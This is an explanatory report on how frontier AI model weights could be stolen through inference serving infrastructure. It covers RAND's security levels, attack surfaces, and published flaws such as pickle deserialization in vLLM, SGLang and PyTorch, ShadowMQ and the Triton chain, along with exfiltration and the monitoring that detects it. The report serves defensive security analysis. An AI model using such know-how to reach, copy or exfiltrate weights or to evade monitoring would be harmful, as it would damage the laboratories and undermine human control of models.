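# Inference serving infrastructure and the security of AI model weights

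## Where the weights sit, and the argument for a weak point

Inference serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that runs a trained AI model, a process called inference, and returns its answers to users. The model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Frontier laboratories, which train models at or near the highest capability of their time, usually keep the weights secret and sell the answers.

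Model weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense of making a model goes into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Those models are old now, but the gap between the two costs explains why a thief would rather copy the weights than repeat the training. A thief also escapes the maker's controls. Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that the company's monitoring no longer applies once someone else runs the model, and that further training can remove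 the model's built-in refusals.

The machines these companies use to serve paying customers may be a weak point. They must keep the weights loaded while they process input from strangers. If the software that handles this input has serious flaws, a stranger might be able to use it to reach the weights.

### One request, from the internet to the GPU

A user uploads a photograph of a circuit board and asks which part has burnt out. The serving stack is all the software between that request and the answer. Its central component is the model server, a program that loads the weights onto GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) and schedules requests. The account below relies on vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, because its documentation is public. Frontier laboratories describe their stacks in far less detail, and their layouts may differ.

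The request first reaches a gateway, the company's entry point from the internet. The gateway checks the user's key, counts the request against the account's limits and passes it to a machine with spare capacity. Anyone can send data to the gateway, and an account is enough to get a request past it. The gateway holds no weights, and it can usually forward the photograph without opening it.

A multimodal input handler opens the photograph. This code fetches and decodes images, audio or video before they reach the model. It turns the compressed file into a grid of pixel values, while another routine splits the question into tokens. In vLLM, a process called the API server does both jobs, according to Mintlify's *Architecture overview*. Each such process has eight threads for loading media by default, according to vLLM's own documentation. Any customer allowed to attach a file can reach this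 code and chooses every byte it interprets.

The API server doesn't need the weights, but on a small installation it typically runs on the same computer as the processes that hold them. Larger installations vary. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Dynamo, a system for spreading inference over many machines, can send images to a separate worker that only encodes them, but it sends video to the worker that runs the language model. The same service may therefore decode images away from the main weights and decode video in the worker that holds them.

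The prepared request next goes to vLLM's engine core. This process queues requests, tracks the memory that each conversation occupies and hands work to the GPUs in a continuous loop. Outsiders should not be able to connect to it directly. It takes requests from the API servers, each of which is connected to every engine core. In larger installations, the model also runs across several machines that exchange data. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all traffic between these machines is insecure by default and that the operator must put them on an isolated network. Someone already on that network is therefore much better placed to attack the system than a customer who can only send requests through the API. The engine core only schedules work, and the weights are held at the next stage.

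Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads the weights in readable form when the service starts. The worker runs the model using a framework (in vLLM's case PyTorch, a general library for the mathematics of neural networks) and, below that, the GPU maker's drivers. Outsiders cannot address the worker directly. The photograph reaches it as arrays of numbers, so in normal operation the customer influences the values the code computes with but not the code itself.

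*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights move from the host computer's memory to the GPU's own memory at start-up and remain there for as long as the service runs. The GPU reads them on every pass through the model but never changes them, and the framework stores them in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order. An intruder who can read that memory can therefore find the same weights there at any time while the service is running.

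The operator decides how much separates the program that opens the photograph from the memory that holds the weights. The separation may be only the boundary between two processes on one computer, or it may be a network link between two computers that carries only arrays of numbers. Much of the disagreement about serving stacks is about which of these a laboratory has built.

### Why encrypted storage does not protect weights in use

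Companies can and should encrypt stored weights. RAND (2024) recommends at least 256-bit encryption at every level of protection above its lowest, with the keys kept in a dedicated management system. This prevents someone who steals a disk or finds a forgotten backup from reading the weights.

Encrypting the stored weights does little against an intruder on the serving machine. To produce a token, the GPU multiplies numbers derived from the request by the weights, so it needs their unencrypted values. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) also notes that the company has to decrypt the files and put them on working machines before anyone can use the weights. The serving machine must therefore either hold the key or receive the files already decrypted. Code that runs with the serving worker's permissions doesn't have to break the encryption, because the worker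 already removed it at start-up.

According to Jain and colleagues, the weights also remain in plain text in the memory of NVIDIA's recent GPUs, even with confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data while a program uses it. Access controls keep other programs out, because decrypting the weights at every read would slow the model too much. The defence that Jain and colleagues propose scrambles the layout of the weights to protect them from someone who reads the memory from outside. They acknowledge that it does not protect against an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system or can read the map from scrambled to real positions. They also treat the serving software as trusted, whereas the argument about serving stacks starts from doubt about that assumption.

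### Flaws, scores and security levels

The flaw that matters most here is remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on a machine over a network. For example, a program that should only read a picture might follow instructions hidden in it, with whatever permissions the program has. A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker's input can reach it. The researcher Mark Dowd, whom RAND quotes, argues that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding the particular bug is a detail.

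Publicly known flaws are listed in a catalogue called CVE and usually get a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, with 9 or more counting as critical. RAND found almost 30,000 critical flaws on record for the decade before its study, across all kinds of software. The score rates the flaw in general and does not reflect whether a given company runs the affected program, or runs it where strangers can reach it. Attackers are also known to have used far fewer flaws than the catalogue holds. One crowdsourced database listed at least 186 flaws from 2022 that attackers had used, though it can count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

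A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed. RAND expects capable attackers to have several at any time. States have ways of collecting them that criminals lack. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that Chinese regulations require researchers with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its offensive units. But intruders often do not need a zero-day. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

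Most writers on the subject now use RAND's five security levels to describe how well a company protects its weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker the system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | What the attacker brings |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
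| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and the company's own disloyal staff | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; staff have fewer resources but start inside |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Institutions that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states | The handful of operations to which they give top priority |

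The levels are based on literature and interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a priority. The scale has lasted despite this disagreement, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended it in 2026 to the know-how behind training.

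The scale also shows that the question about serving stacks is more useful to ask about weaker attackers than about the most capable states. In 2024 RAND held that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal for a government programme, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. If that is right, few people would be surprised that such a state could get in through the serving stack, since it could probably get in some other way too. It is much less obvious whether ten criminals with a million dollars could get in through the serving stack.

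### Theft, copying and sabotage

Theft of weights means carrying off the numbers themselves. Two other threats often appear under the same heading, and both work differently.

Someone can copy a model through its answers without breaking into anything. In distillation, they send the service many questions and train a new model to imitate the replies. In extraction, they try to calculate the actual weights from the replies. Researchers have done this through ordinary paid access for a small part of several OpenAI models (the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers). The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether extraction could work for a whole model, with views ranging from "very easy to obviously infeasible". Neither method needs a flaw in the serving software, so repairing that software won't stop them, but limiting use and monitoring for unusual patterns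 of questions might.

Sabotage changes what the model does, or stops it from working. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a single compromised inference server makes sabotage possible as well as theft, since the server could return manipulated answers. RAND's study covered only the loss of the weights, not the integrity of models, while Nevo later listed theft, malicious modification and sabotage separately. The separation matters because a saboteur has less to do than a thief, who has to move an enormous file out of the building unnoticed.

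### What "weak point" can mean

People who call the serving stack a weak point may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

They may mean that it is the easiest route, requiring less money, skill and risk than anything else an attacker could try, from bribing an engineer to breaking into a data centre.

People who call inference serving a weak point may mean that it is the route to the weights that owners do least to defend. The least defended route may not be the easiest to exploit. A laboratory might neglect its serving software, yet the weights could still be hard to steal that way because they are so large. It might also spend heavily on guarding against its own staff and find that they remain the easiest way in.

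Or they may mean that nobody can close the route while the model is on sale. A company can delete stray copies of the weights and let fewer employees access them, but it cannot sell the model without taking requests from customers. OpenAI contrasts weights in this respect with the master keys used to certify websites and the "cold wallets" used to store cryptocurrency, both of which their owners can keep off the internet.

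Nobody can close this route, but it may be possible to narrow it. For companies aiming at SL3, RAND suggests a serving interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. That would remove image decoders from the attack surface, but it would also rule out every product that takes images or speech, including the one used by the customer with the circuit board.

### The argument in five premises

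Set out in full, the case that serving stacks are a realistic route to the weights of a frontier model runs as follows.

1. Readable weights must be on machines that process input from outsiders.
2. The software on those machines has flaws that let input run code.
3. The stacks of frontier laboratories share such flaws.
4. Code running there can reach the weights and get them out.
5. All this is no harder than the other ways of stealing weights.

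The first four premises describe a route that fails if any one of them is false, and the fifth gives an attacker a reason to choose it. Not every claim about a weak point needs all five. Premise 1 is almost enough to show that nobody can close the route while the model is on sale. The claim that it is the least defended route requires premises 2 and 3, plus some knowledge of how well laboratories guard everything else. Only the claim that it is the easiest route, or tied for easiest, requires all five. The argument about sabotage needs fewer premises because a saboteur doesn't have to get anything out of the building.

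Premise 1 has the best support, some of it from the industry. RAND treats it as a basic technical assumption that customers need these models online, and adds that this limits how far a company can isolate them. OpenAI wrote in the same year that users must be able to send requests to "infrastructure hosting the model weights", and that this makes the infrastructure a target for hackers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, single out inference servers for the same reason. The main doubt is about the word "machines" in the premise. All three sources refer more loosely to servers or infrastructure, and a laboratory could open customers' files on one computer and keep the weights on another.

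Publicly documented flaws in machine learning software support premise 2. RAND's examples include remote code execution in TorchServe, a model server for PyTorch, and in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He blamed the rush to market, unaudited GPU firmware, and software with sprawling dependencies. But customers may be unable to reach even a severe flaw, for instance if it is on an internal connection that a careful operator never exposes.

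Premise 3 extends the record of flaws found in public software to private systems, and it has the least direct evidence. Nevo notes that leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines of code, which makes a stack without serious flaws hard to imagine. But those flaws may not be the ones researchers found in public components, and outsiders cannot see whether a laboratory has replaced, repaired or isolated those components.

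Premise 4 involves two tasks. An intruder who lands on a machine without weights has to move to one that has them, usually with credentials found on the first machine. This is called lateral movement. The intruder then has to carry the weights out without permission, which is called exfiltration. The main reason to doubt the premise is that frontier weights run to terabytes, and a company can monitor or cap what leaves its network. How much that helps depends on how much ordinary traffic a thief could hide the weights in. For a one-terabyte model with roughly one terabyte of ordinary traffic a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a thief could get the weights out in about a day by hiding them in normal answers, and that their detection method would stretch this to more than 200 days.

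Premise 5 compares the serving stack with many other routes to the weights. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights and scores the feasibility of each. Exploiting flaws in machine learning software is one entry on a list that also includes stolen passwords, bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. The premise is open to doubt because an attacker who can trick or pay an employee with access to the weights may never need to touch the software that answers customers.

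## Flaws in model files and machine learning frameworks

Before a service can answer requests, its operator has to load the model from files. Besides the weights, the program needs a description of how to arrange them into layers and how to turn input into numbers. For years, developers usually saved a model as a bundle of Python objects with instructions for rebuilding them, so loading a model often meant running code that came with it.

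Some model file formats can carry instructions, so a valid file can run commands chosen by its author even when the program that opens it works as designed. Other formats hold only data, but a mistake in the parser (the code that reads the file) can let a malformed file do harm. Programmers can fix a faulty parser with an update, but if a format is designed to run instructions, they can only limit those instructions or stop using the format.

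### Pickle and PyTorch's restricted mode

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions that Python follows to turn the saved bytes back into objects, a process called deserialization. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki calls this "inherently unsafe" because the file can make Python import and run any function. The danger is greater when a program unpickles data that arrives over a network.

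PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs". The project does not treat harm from an untrusted model as a vulnerability in PyTorch, so counts of published flaws leave out much of the danger from pickle files.

PyTorch's developers responded with a restricted loading mode. It imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list, which is enough to rebuild ordinary weights. They began warning users in version 2.4 and made the mode the default in version 2.6. They said only that the change would "incrementally improve the safety" of loading.

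The restricted mode had flaws too. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), published in April 2025 in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a malicious file could run code despite the restrictions. The reporter noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation considered the mode safe, so careful users had chosen it for protection it did not fully provide. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw. The security policy packaged with that version called restricted loading "secure to our knowledge" but warned that it had a much larger attack surface than a simpler format would have.

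Another flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted reader, which was meant to make pickle safer, failed to check some of the steps and sizes in a file. This could corrupt memory and possibly let an attacker run code. The severity scores of the two flaws, 9.3 and 8.8, are not directly comparable because they use different versions of the CVSS scale and because whoever scored the first assumed that the victim need not do anything, although someone has to load the file.

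### Code that comes with the model

Even a model with harmless weight files may need its own code. On the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can publish a model, a model's repository can hold Python files next to the weights. Developers include these files when a model's design is too new for the standard libraries. Operators of vLLM can allow such code by turning on a setting called "trust remote code", and the server should refuse to run the code when the setting is off.

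vLLM's maintainers have had to repair this setting three times. The first flaw, which they disclosed in December 2025, lay in the code that reads the configuration of one model family. It fetched and ran Python from the Hub even when the operator had forbidden it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448* adds that a harmless-looking repository could point to a second one that held the malicious code, so an operator who inspected only the first would have found nothing wrong. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation the day after disclosure. Scorers disagreed about the severity: according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448*, a page by a cloud security company, the US government's vulnerability database gave it 8.8 and GitHub gave it 7.1.

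MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* describes the second, broader flaw, in which vLLM ran a repository's code at startup without checking the setting. The attacker needed some influence over the repository or local folder from which the server loaded its model. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8.

The third flaw remained after both repairs. In the files for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, programmers had permanently set the setting to "on". The flaw entered the public catalogue twice, first in March 2026 as CVE-2026-27893 and again in May as NVD's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026). The May entry, in the US government database, classes it as an incomplete fix of the earlier two flaws. The March advisory, OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), explains that the earlier repairs were still in place but covered different paths through the code. That suggests a weakness in the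 design, because if each part of the program has to respect the setting separately, support for a new model can bring the flaw back.

In *CVE-2026-4944*, the software company Red Hat advises operators to load only trusted models and to restrict the server's network access to outside repositories, a defence that does not depend on the setting.

### Formats that hold only data

GGUF files store the weights and settings of models that people run with llama.cpp, a program written in C and C++, or Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally. The files contain no executable code, but the parser multiplies sizes declared in the file to work out how much memory to reserve. If the product is too large for the number of bits available to store it, it wraps round to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then reserves too little memory and may write past the end of it.

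llama.cpp's maintainers repaired a flaw of this kind, which OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes, in the summer of 2025. The repair overlooked part of the same file. Spain's national cybersecurity institute published the remaining flaw in March 2026, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026). That month also brought Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), about a different calculation that could yield 4 megabytes where the true answer ran to exabytes. The possible consequence was remote code execution, and build b7824 has the fix.

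Flaws can also affect how a server reads files other than model files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) describes a flaw in the code that llama.cpp uses to restore the saved state of a conversation. The flaw, which has a severity of 9.2, could corrupt the weights in memory or let an attacker run code. The attacker first needs permission to write to a directory on the server, which an ordinary customer should not have.

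Ollama's flaw was easier for outsiders to reach. Its GGUF loader could read beyond the end of the memory set aside for a file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that the interface that accepted these files required no login in the standard distribution. An outsider could therefore supply a file that triggered the flaw and recover parts of the server's memory, including access keys, system prompts and users' conversations. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) put the number of servers likely affected at more than 300,000. The flaw did not let an attacker run commands, but an intruder could use stolen keys for lateral movement.

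| Flaw | Affected software | Severity | What the attacker needs | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch up to 2.5.1 | 9.3 | Someone to load a malicious file in restricted mode | 2.6.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch before 2.10.0 | 8.8 | Someone to load a malicious file in restricted mode | 2.10.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM before 0.11.1 | 8.8 or 7.1 | Someone to load a model that points to malicious code | 0.11.1 | Wiz |
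| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM from 0.10.1, before 0.14.0 | 8.8 | Influence over the model folder or repository | 0.14.0 | MITRE, OSV |
| CVE-2026-4944, also CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM from 0.10.1, before 0.18.0 | 8.8 | Someone to load a malicious NemotronVL or KimiK25 repository | 0.18.0 | Red Hat, OSV |
| CVE-2025-53630 | llama.cpp | 8.9 | Someone to load a malicious GGUF file | Commit 26a48ad | OSV |
| CVE-2026-27940 | llama.cpp before b8146 | 7.8 | Someone to load a malicious GGUF file | b8146 | INCIBE |
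| CVE-2026-7482 | Ollama before 0.17.1 | 9.1 | Network access to the server's interface | 0.17.1 | The Hacker News |

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to store weights in files that contain no executable code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the layout as a text header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Safetensors is now the default format on the Hugging Face Hub, and its maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers toward using it in PyTorch itself.

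Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining the safetensors library in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none of high severity. One was an integer overflow in a size calculation, much like the later ones in llama.cpp. Some of the safety that people credit to the format comes from Rust, the language the library is written in. Rust checks each access to a block of memory, so a malicious file that triggered the overflow would crash the program instead of overwriting its memory.

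The auditors gave most prominence to another problem, which was that anyone could append data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. One file could therefore be valid in two formats, and two programs could load different models from it. A company might check one model and then run the other. To demonstrate the trick, the auditors published their report as a file that opens as both a PDF and a ZIP archive. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data at the end. It resolved nine of the ten findings and left a minor one about empty blocks, because PyTorch produces such blocks.

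EleutherAI helped to commission the audit, and its summary, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, reported no critical flaw leading to code execution. This is a fair description of the format, but it leaves out the tool for converting old files. The tool had to open pickle files to convert them, and it did so without restrictions. Dahlgren and colleagues could not rate the severity because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the tool on its own servers. The "resolved" status for this finding means that Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message.

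Hugging Face ran a service that converted pickle files to Safetensors. *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face's AI Platform* (Security Boulevard, 2024) reported that in February 2024 researchers at the start-up HiddenLayer outlined how attackers could compromise the service. Safetensors had removed the danger for people who loaded the converted files, but whoever converted them still had to handle pickle.

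The safetensors format also does not protect against Python code that comes with a model. An operator who stores every weight as safetensors could still be exposed to vLLM's "trust remote code" flaws. The format also provides no way to verify that the numbers in a file are the ones the model's developer trained.

### Uploaded models at hosting services

Companies that host other people's models routinely accept files from strangers. Wiz tested what a customer could do with such a file and published the results in 2024. It called the problems it found at two companies critical but gave no CVSS scores.

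Wiz researchers uploaded a private model in pickle format to Hugging Face and sent it a request, which made code in the model file run on the company's servers. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and flagged dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users relied on the format. A common default setting in the cloud cluster let the researchers take on the identity of the machine running their code and collect secrets that gave access to other parts of the system. They concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. They also found that they could overwrite other customers' stored application images in a separate Hugging Face service for hosting applications.

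Wiz recommended blocking customers' code from reaching the service that hands out machine identities, and requiring a login for the image store. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and more strictly isolated the environments where models run. It kept support for pickle as a "middle ground" but did not rule out ending that support.

The second company, Replicate, let customers upload a whole container, a package that includes a model and the software to run it. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the researchers could not easily break out of their container to the machine running it. But their container shared a network with another that was already logged in to a queue of many customers' requests. Using that container's connection to the queue, the researchers intercepted a request from a second account of their own, read the prompt and the answer, and showed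 that they could change the answer. Replicate fixed the problem promptly after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and no customer data was compromised. Wiz later found similar issues in SAP AI Core, according to TechTarget.

Both companies expected customers' models to run code, but the separation between customers failed. This is relevant to the lateral movement in premise 4.

### How a malicious file could reach a frontier laboratory

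A frontier laboratory mostly serves weights that it trained itself. The customer with the circuit board can choose the photograph but not the model file, so most of the flaws in the table are useless to them or anyone else who can only send requests. Only the Ollama flaw lets an outsider supply the file directly, and only where the operator has left that interface open. The published flaws therefore support premise 2 less than their severity scores suggest, since an attacker must usually get a file or a piece of software into the laboratory's pipeline first.

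Customer fine-tuning, in which a customer has a model trained further for their own purposes, may give attackers a route into the provider's systems, depending on what the customer supplies. Example conversations are only text, but a service that accepts customers' own models faces much the same risk as Hugging Face. Google develops frontier models and also sells this kind of hosting. *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes how a poisoned public model, once a team deployed it on Google's Vertex AI platform, could steal the team's other models and its fine-tuned adapters (small sets of weights added to a larger model). Those assets belong to customers, and being able to steal them falls far short of being able to steal Gemini's weights.

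Laboratories may also download other developers' models, for example to compare them with their own, and some public models are malicious. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* reports PyTorch files on Hugging Face and similar platforms with backdoors that run system commands when someone loads the file. Security Boulevard reported that researchers at the software company JFrog found a model that connected to an outside server, and that they found more copies of the same payload soon after the model's removal. Loading such a file would probably do little harm on an isolated test machine, but it could be serious on a machine with credentials for the company's weight storage.

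Software dependencies are easier to overlook than models. When Dahlgren and colleagues audited safetensors, it set no minimum version for most of the Python packages it relied on, so an installer could have chosen an old release with known flaws. For one of those packages, every release except the latest had a critical code-execution flaw. Hugging Face has since specified the versions, but a laboratory that uses hundreds of packages has to specify safe versions for all of them.

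Even a laboratory that loads nothing from outside is at risk on its research clusters, because many employees can write to files that others load. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had used malicious code to disrupt the training of one of its models. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reported that the company said its business had not suffered and that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

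ByteDance's reported statement did not explain how the intern disrupted the training. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) relayed a local media report that the intern, unhappy with how the team allocated resources, had exploited a Hugging Face vulnerability to put destructive code into shared models. In a post, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited the case as an example of code hidden in checkpoints, the snapshots of a model saved during training. If that is right, storing the checkpoints as safetensors would have blocked this method, but it would not necessarily have stopped the intern, who also attacked the training in other ways, according to the post.

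## Flaws in model servers and their internal links

Once a model server has loaded its weights, it handles a steady stream of messages, some from customers and many from other parts of the same service. Many of the model server flaws with the highest severity scores are in the links between those parts, which customers normally cannot reach.

### Why one model runs on many machines

A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, but a single GPU holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so the operator has to divide the model among several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results as they go. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds different layers and passes its results to the next. A busy service also runs several copies of the divided model and splits requests among them.

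Operators may also split the work by type, with one machine encoding images, another processing the prompt and another generating the answer. These machines have to send each other the KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. vLLM's warning about insecure traffic between machines also covers these transfers.

The machines send each other arrays of numbers and instructions, such as which request to run next. In Python programs these instructions are often objects, and pickle is the easiest way to send an object. Loading a pickle can run code, so if a machine loads pickles from any sender, anyone who can connect to it can run code on it.

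Developers often left authentication out of these links because they expected the network to keep strangers out. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper about decoy AI servers, describes a recurring pattern in which AI serving software is designed for a trusted network but leaves the operator to provide one. One of its examples is Ray, a system for running AI work on a cluster of machines. Ray's control dashboard has no login by design, and according to Ray's documentation, operators should rely on a firewall.

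Even an operator who follows the instructions can end up with an exposed internal link. vLLM's developers gave a PyTorch component a private address, but the component listened on all of the machine's network interfaces. The same part of vLLM unpickled the data it received, so other networks might have been able to reach an unsafe link. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch's developers said the behaviour was intentional, and vLLM's developers had to work around it.

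### Interfaces for customers and for the cluster

A customer-facing interface accepts requests from anyone with an account, and sometimes from anyone at all, while an internal interface lets the service's own processes exchange work. When the customer with the circuit board uploads a photograph, the upload triggers many internal messages, but the API server composes them. An outsider could send one directly only if the operator had exposed the internal interface by mistake, or if the outsider already controlled a machine on the cluster's network.

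An outsider could gain initial access through a flaw in a customer-facing interface, whereas a flaw in an internal interface mostly helps an attacker who already has access.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library, and unpickled them without checking who had sent them. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data, that October.

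The researchers then found nearly identical code in the internal links of vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research system from Microsoft. They published all the findings in November 2025 and called the pattern ShadowMQ.

Oligo blames copying between projects. The evidence is good for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also reports that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence is weaker for the others, because Oligo found the pattern first in Meta's code but does not show that vLLM's or NVIDIA's developers took it from there. ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenient function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, and its documentation has few warnings about the danger, so teams could have made the same mistake independently.

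NVIDIA fixed its flaw by keeping the link and adding a check that each message comes from a program holding a secret key, which suggests that authentication had been feasible earlier. Modular instead switched to MessagePack, another data-only format. Modular's flaw had affected only servers with an experimental feature turned on, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*.

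Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed because a new engine without the flaw had replaced the old one as the default. But the maintainers said in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* that they had decided not to fix the old engine, because the repair would be invasive and few people should still need it. They also said the flaw only affected models split by tensor parallelism across several hosts, which they did not expect to be common. That may be true of vLLM's users in general, but it is less reassuring for a company whose model is too large for one machine, since it has to split the model across machines in some way.

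When Oligo published, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's repairs were incomplete.

### The same mistake in later software

In February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two more unsafe deserialization flaws in SGLang, both with a severity score of 9.8. One was in the part that generates images and other media, and the other was in a link that carries encoded input between machines. Both features are optional, and a default SGLang server that handles only text was not affected.

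Stepansky found more than 20 places where SGLang's code unpickled data. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers handle disclosures, had written a proposed patch for the maintainers, but they did not respond before he published. Version 0.5.10 later fixed both flaws, according to CERT/CC.

CERT/CC disclosed three further flaws in SGLang, including CVE-2026-7301, another case of unsafe deserialization. In July 2026 it published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). At the time of both disclosures, there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied. In another CERT/CC notice, Cullen observed that SGLang still enabled pickled messages between processes by default.

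Researchers also found unauthenticated pickle links in three other programs:

- LMDeploy, a model server, had a flaw with a severity of 9.3. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization in the Disaggregated Serving* explains that the program did check the type of each message, but only after unpickling it. Version 0.16.0 has the fix.
- KTransformers also had a flaw rated 9.3, which its developers have fixed, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026).
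- AITER, a library for AMD's GPUs, has a flaw rated 9.8 in versions up to 0.1.14, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121*.

Publicity about ShadowMQ evidently did not lead developers everywhere to search their own code for the pattern.

### The Triton chain

The clearest published case of a takeover through the interface that answers ordinary requests involves NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models from many frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (August 2025) describes three weaknesses in or around Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python.

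The backend exchanges data with a helper process through shared memory, which more than one program can read and change. The name of this memory area should stay private, but an error message could disclose it to a client. Triton also lets clients use shared memory to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network, but it did not check whether the area a client named was the client's own. The backend relied on its private area being intact, so someone who altered the contents could corrupt the backend's memory or interfere with its internal messages.

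Together, the three weaknesses could let someone without a login take control of the server, although one of them, an error message that reveals too much, would usually be a minor flaw. Wiz warned that such an attacker could steal models, read users' data or manipulate answers, and it withheld the details of the attack's last stage. NVIDIA received the report on 15 May 2025 and released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August.

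Other researchers attacked Triton at Pwn2Own, a contest with prizes for demonstrating new flaws. One entry, by Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, used a message that could make the server write past the end of a block of memory. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025), an attacker who had not logged in could combine this flaw with others to run code as root, the account with full control of the system. The flaw was in Triton's handling of internal messages, the same general area Wiz had reported on weeks earlier. NVIDIA has fixed this flaw too.

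The Triton chain shows that an attacker can gain full control of a model server through its request interface, but a paying customer of a well-designed service might not have been able to use the chain. Although clients send their requests to Triton's interface, a laboratory using Triton would probably put a gateway in front of it. A gateway that passed on only ordinary questions and answers might block the shared-memory feature.

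### Disclosures in autumn 2026

LMCache is an add-on that stores KV caches and shares them between model servers such as vLLM. On 7 October 2026 the software company JFrog disclosed that one of LMCache's modes unpickled messages from anyone who could connect. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a severity of 9.8 and no available fix. A fix followed within ten days. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a restricted data format, and the official containers no longer run LMCache as root.

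By default, LMCache accepted connections only from the machine it ran on. Operators had to change this to share a cache between machines. The project's own example for clusters made LMCache reachable on every network interface, so an operator who copied it would have had the less safe configuration.

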